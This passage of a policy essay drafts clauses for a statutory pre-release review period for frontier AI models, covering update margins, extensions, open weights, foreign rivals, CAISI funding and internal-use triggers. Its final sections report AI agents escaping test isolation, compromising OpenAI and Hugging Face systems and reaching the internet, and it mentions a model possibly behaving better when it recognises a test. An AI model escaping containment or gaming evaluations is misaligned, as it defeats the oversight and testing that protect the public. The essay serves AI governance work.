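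Two review periods would work better than one, such as 45 days for a new model and 14 for a minor update. Testers need about 14 days to confirm that a model hasn't changed much and to attack its safeguards again. If only the first of OpenAI's four versions had needed the longer review, the total would have fallen to 87 days.

Defining a minor update is harder. Suppose the shorter period applies to any model that scores within 5 points of its predecessor on a specified test. A developer could release four updates, each scoring 4 points higher than the last, and gain 16 points without a full review. Comparing each update with the last model that had the full 45 days prevents this, because the second update would be 8 points ahead, which exceeds the 5-point limit.

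Ability scores also miss some dangers. Judging by its name, GPT-6.1 Astra was a routine update, and OpenAI shelved it because of poor alignment results. The reviewer therefore needs a way to move a model to the longer period, with a short deadline for doing so. The clause could read:

> A developer shall submit a frontier model at least 45 days before general release. The minimum is 14 days if the model exceeds the last model that received a 45-day review by no more than the published margin. Within 5 days of submission, the agency may move a model to the 45-day period if it gives written reasons.

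The developer would know by day 5 which period applied. The agency could keep its test questions secret as long as it published the margin and told developers their scores.

### A serious finding on day 40

Testers may discover something alarming five days before the fixed period ends. Khan suggested a time-limited extension for reviews that run late. An extension of 15 days would give the developer about a week to fix the problem and the testers another week to check the fix. A developer that submitted its model on 1 March could promise customers a release on 15 April, or by 30 April if the review were extended.

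The record of chemical and merger reviews suggests that extensions become routine, or that companies "volunteer" for them, unless the law limits the grounds. An agency that is short of staff will always have a reason to ask for more time. A tighter version would say:

> The agency may extend the period once, by no more than 15 days, if its director describes in writing a specific danger testers have found and the work that remains. A shortage of staff or equipment does not justify an extension. An extension that the developer offers counts as this one extension.

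Fifteen days won't be enough in every case. If testers have confirmed a danger and the developer has no fix, somebody needs the power to stop the release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment when a developer violates clear standards or a model poses substantial risks to public safety. "Substantial risks" is a loose test for an emergency power, since an official could probably find such risks in any frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk is narrower, and a first order under the Act lapses after 45 days. If a power like that were available, Congress could keep the ordinary extension short.

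### Weaker versions and late changes

Under a fixed window, a developer could start the clock early by submitting a half-trained model, then keep improving it until release. METR and UK AISI have both tested checkpoints that differed from the released model, though there was no sign that the developers acted in bad faith. A fixed window would give developers a stronger reason to submit early.

One remedy is to tie the period to a particular version of the model. The developer can send the agency a cryptographic hash of the weights, which changes if anyone alters a single number. But a larger computing budget can improve a model's performance without any change to the weights. A developer could submit a model with a small budget and sell it with a large one, so it should have to declare both budgets.

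Restarting the clock after every change would discourage repairs. A developer that could fix a flaw on day 40, at the price of another two weeks' wait, might decide to leave it alone. The clause has to let such repairs through:

> A developer shall release only the version it submitted, with no more computing or tools than it declared. Before releasing a materially changed version, it shall give new notice and wait 14 days. A change that the agency requested, or that only adds restrictions, does not restart the period.

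"Materially" could mean a change larger than the published margin for updates, so the agency wouldn't have to make a separate judgement. No notice rule can deal with a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, as Apollo suspected GPT-5.5 might, because the result would be wrong even if the released weights were identical to the tested ones.

### Open weights

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's directive, but a developer can't switch off a model after publishing its weights. Khan points out that the developer can't observe incidents either, so a framework built on incident reports exempts open models in practice.

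A mistake in releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so time before release is worth more. This favours a 90-day period, with room for a second round of testing. Anyone with the weights can try to strip out the safeguards, so testers would also need to retrain the model to see what other people could make it do. They could save some time by skipping most of the tests of those safeguards.

Open-source developers could fairly object that many of them have little money to sit out three months. Staging the release would meet part of this objection:

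> A developer shall not publish the weights of a frontier model until 90 days after submission. It may offer the model from servers it controls after 45 days.

The developer could earn money from day 45, and the public would spend six weeks trying to break the model while the developer could still withdraw it. Amazon's researchers found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards in only two days. The developer would have to keep the weights secure during those six weeks, which Stability AI failed to do in 2022.

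### Competitors abroad

If a Chinese developer can launch immediately, every American developer loses 45 days to it with each new model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from OpenAI, that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, whereas under shared rules each would know what its rivals had to do.

A statute can place the same burden on everyone who sells in the United States, wherever they trained their models. Warner's 21-day bill partly does this by covering models that enter "interstate or foreign commerce". A foreign developer could still sell elsewhere first, and Americans could download weights published abroad.

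Congress could also shorten the wait when it no longer protects anybody, as with GPT-2 once other developers had released larger models. Both points fit in one clause:

> This Act applies to any frontier model offered to customers in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. The agency shall shorten the period to 14 days if it finds that an equally capable model is already in general use without restrictions.

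This is the weakest of the replies. A developer that loses customers in Asia for 45 days does not recover the loss, and the exception works only if the agency tests foreign models promptly, though the administration's 2027 budget request for CAISI includes money for evaluating Chinese models, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

### Three models and one team

A clause that sets a number of days for testing is useful only if someone is free to do the testing. Suppose a single team needs 20 business days for each model, and three developers submit models A, B and C on the same Wednesday. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026. If the team starts the next morning, a limit of 45 calendar days gives it 32 business days, enough to finish A and a little over half of B.

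| Model | Testing done when the 45 days end | Testing would finish on | Extra wait if the model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of it | Day 28 | None |
| B | 12 of 20 business days | Day 56 | 11 days |
| C | None | Day 84 | 39 days |

If models are released by default when the period expires, B and C go on sale on day 45, and the people a missed flaw would hurt bear the risk. If models are blocked by default, the two developers wait a combined 50 more days, and their customers wait too. At the invented figure used earlier, $2 million a day in lost sales, the block costs the developers $100 million.

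The less harmful default depends on how often testing finds a serious flaw. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw that the full 20 days of testing would reveal, and that testers are equally likely to find it on any of those days. Releasing on day 45 then carries a 4% chance of missing a flaw in B and a 10% chance of missing one in C. The block is worth its $100 million cost if a missed flaw would do more than about $700 million of damage on average. If only 1% of models had such a flaw, the damage would have to exceed $7 billion. Nobody knows the true rate, which is partly why people who otherwise agree can disagree about the default.

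The team could also use its time better. Four days of automated tests on each of the three models would take 12 business days and leave 20 for whichever looked worst. Every model would be tested before release, though two would get only a quick check. Splitting the time equally would give each model less than 11 days, which is worse if one of them clearly needs a thorough test.

With release as the default, a developer that wanted a light review could submit its model when rivals were submitting theirs. Advance booking would help the agency prepare:

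> A developer shall tell the agency its planned submission date at least 60 days ahead. If the agency cannot test a model with its own staff, it shall assign the work to an approved outside evaluator, and the period stays the same.

Outside evaluators may not be ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that an independent private market for evaluations doesn't exist yet, and that government has to do them at first.

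### What CAISI can handle

Most proposals would give the job to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million because it also counts $5 million from this year's half of a $10 million loan.

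CAISI doesn't appear to publish its headcount, but Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if none of it went to computing. CAISI's staff also have to write standards, study foreign models and advise other agencies.

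CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two years after its first partnerships with developers. One team spending 20 business days on each would have needed more than three years. Either CAISI ran several evaluations at once or, more likely, many of them were much shorter.

Several groups have estimated what a larger CAISI would cost. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the highest figures, for an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing.

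| Version of CAISI | Annual funding |
|---|---|
| This year, including the loan | About $15 million |
| A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, as Transformer described it in July | $20 million |
| Basic evaluations and standards, by the Institute for Progress' estimate | $26 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Every task in the president's AI plan that bears on readiness, by the same estimate | $84 million |
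| The Federation of American Scientists' enlarged centre | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

More testers would cost far less than either default. A ten-person team would cost about $4.5 million a year, including the institute's allowances for overheads, outside contracts and computing. Two extra teams would have cleared the queue in the example for $9 million, whereas a single blocked queue cost the developers $100 million. If a team tested 12 models a year, a fee of less than $400,000 per model would cover its cost. The FDA charged almost $2.4 million for a drug application in 2016.

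Funding won't solve all of CAISI's problems, though. ABC News reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps funding.

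In June, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company switched it off, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. A statute could require CAISI to send its findings to the developer and named officials by the last day of the window, and to publish a summary at release. Officials could still ignore the findings, but the published summary would help other people notice.

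### Is public release too late a trigger?

All of these clauses measure their periods back from release, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened well before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal hacking test, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes.

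Letting employees use a model carries risks, but it is also a good way to find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored access for some employees. A compulsory wait before any staff use would have delayed the discovery of these failures.

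OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before staff can use the model, and another before release. Before giving employees a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions, EconoTimes reports. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework also required safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" abilities, even if OpenAI didn't plan to release it. OpenAI runs these reviews itself, so it can change the standard or the timing.

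A window tied to release would never start for a model that stays inside the company. In November, Mills reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some also questioned whether to train new ones at all. Such models can be very useful to their owners. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

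A long wait before release, such as 45 days, could encourage a company to keep a model in-house and sell what it produces. One idea in Mills' report is to give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and business while the model itself stays in-house. A statute should therefore count the sale of a product that runs on a model as a release of that model. Otherwise a developer could avoid the window by selling such a product instead of offering the model directly.

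Several proposals would start oversight earlier. In the June framework that Khan annotated, OpenAI accepted that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough, and proposed periodic outside assessments that would also cover powerful models used internally. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It described full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments from evidence, as something to build towards. OpenAI's later proposal for shared checks would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each new level of ability, but it doesn't define the levels.

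A trigger might be unnecessary if outside assessors worked inside the company and could see enough. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot with four evaluators appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

For a statute, the start of staff use is probably the most practical of these points. A company knows when it gives employees a model outside the research environment, and OpenAI already holds a review then. The law could require notice and access without a wait:

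> A developer shall notify the agency on the day employees first use a frontier model outside the research environment, and give the agency's testers access from that day. General release may follow no sooner than 45 days later.

If employees normally used a model for six weeks before launch, this rule would add only about three days. The agency could also test models the company never sold. The clause on late changes would still apply, since a model may improve substantially during those weeks.

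The drawback is a longer queue for testing. Companies use some versions internally that they never release, and Khan expects the volume of assessments to grow if internal deployments multiply. If CAISI can't test three models at once, it couldn't test every internal model. Congress could limit the duty to models that exceed anything the company has on sale by the same published margin used for updates.

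Even this trigger would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test in the research stage. A 45-day wait before each such test would nearly halt research, and it wouldn't contain the model once the test began. Developers at that stage need isolation, monitoring and a fast way to stop the model. OpenAI says its system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes.
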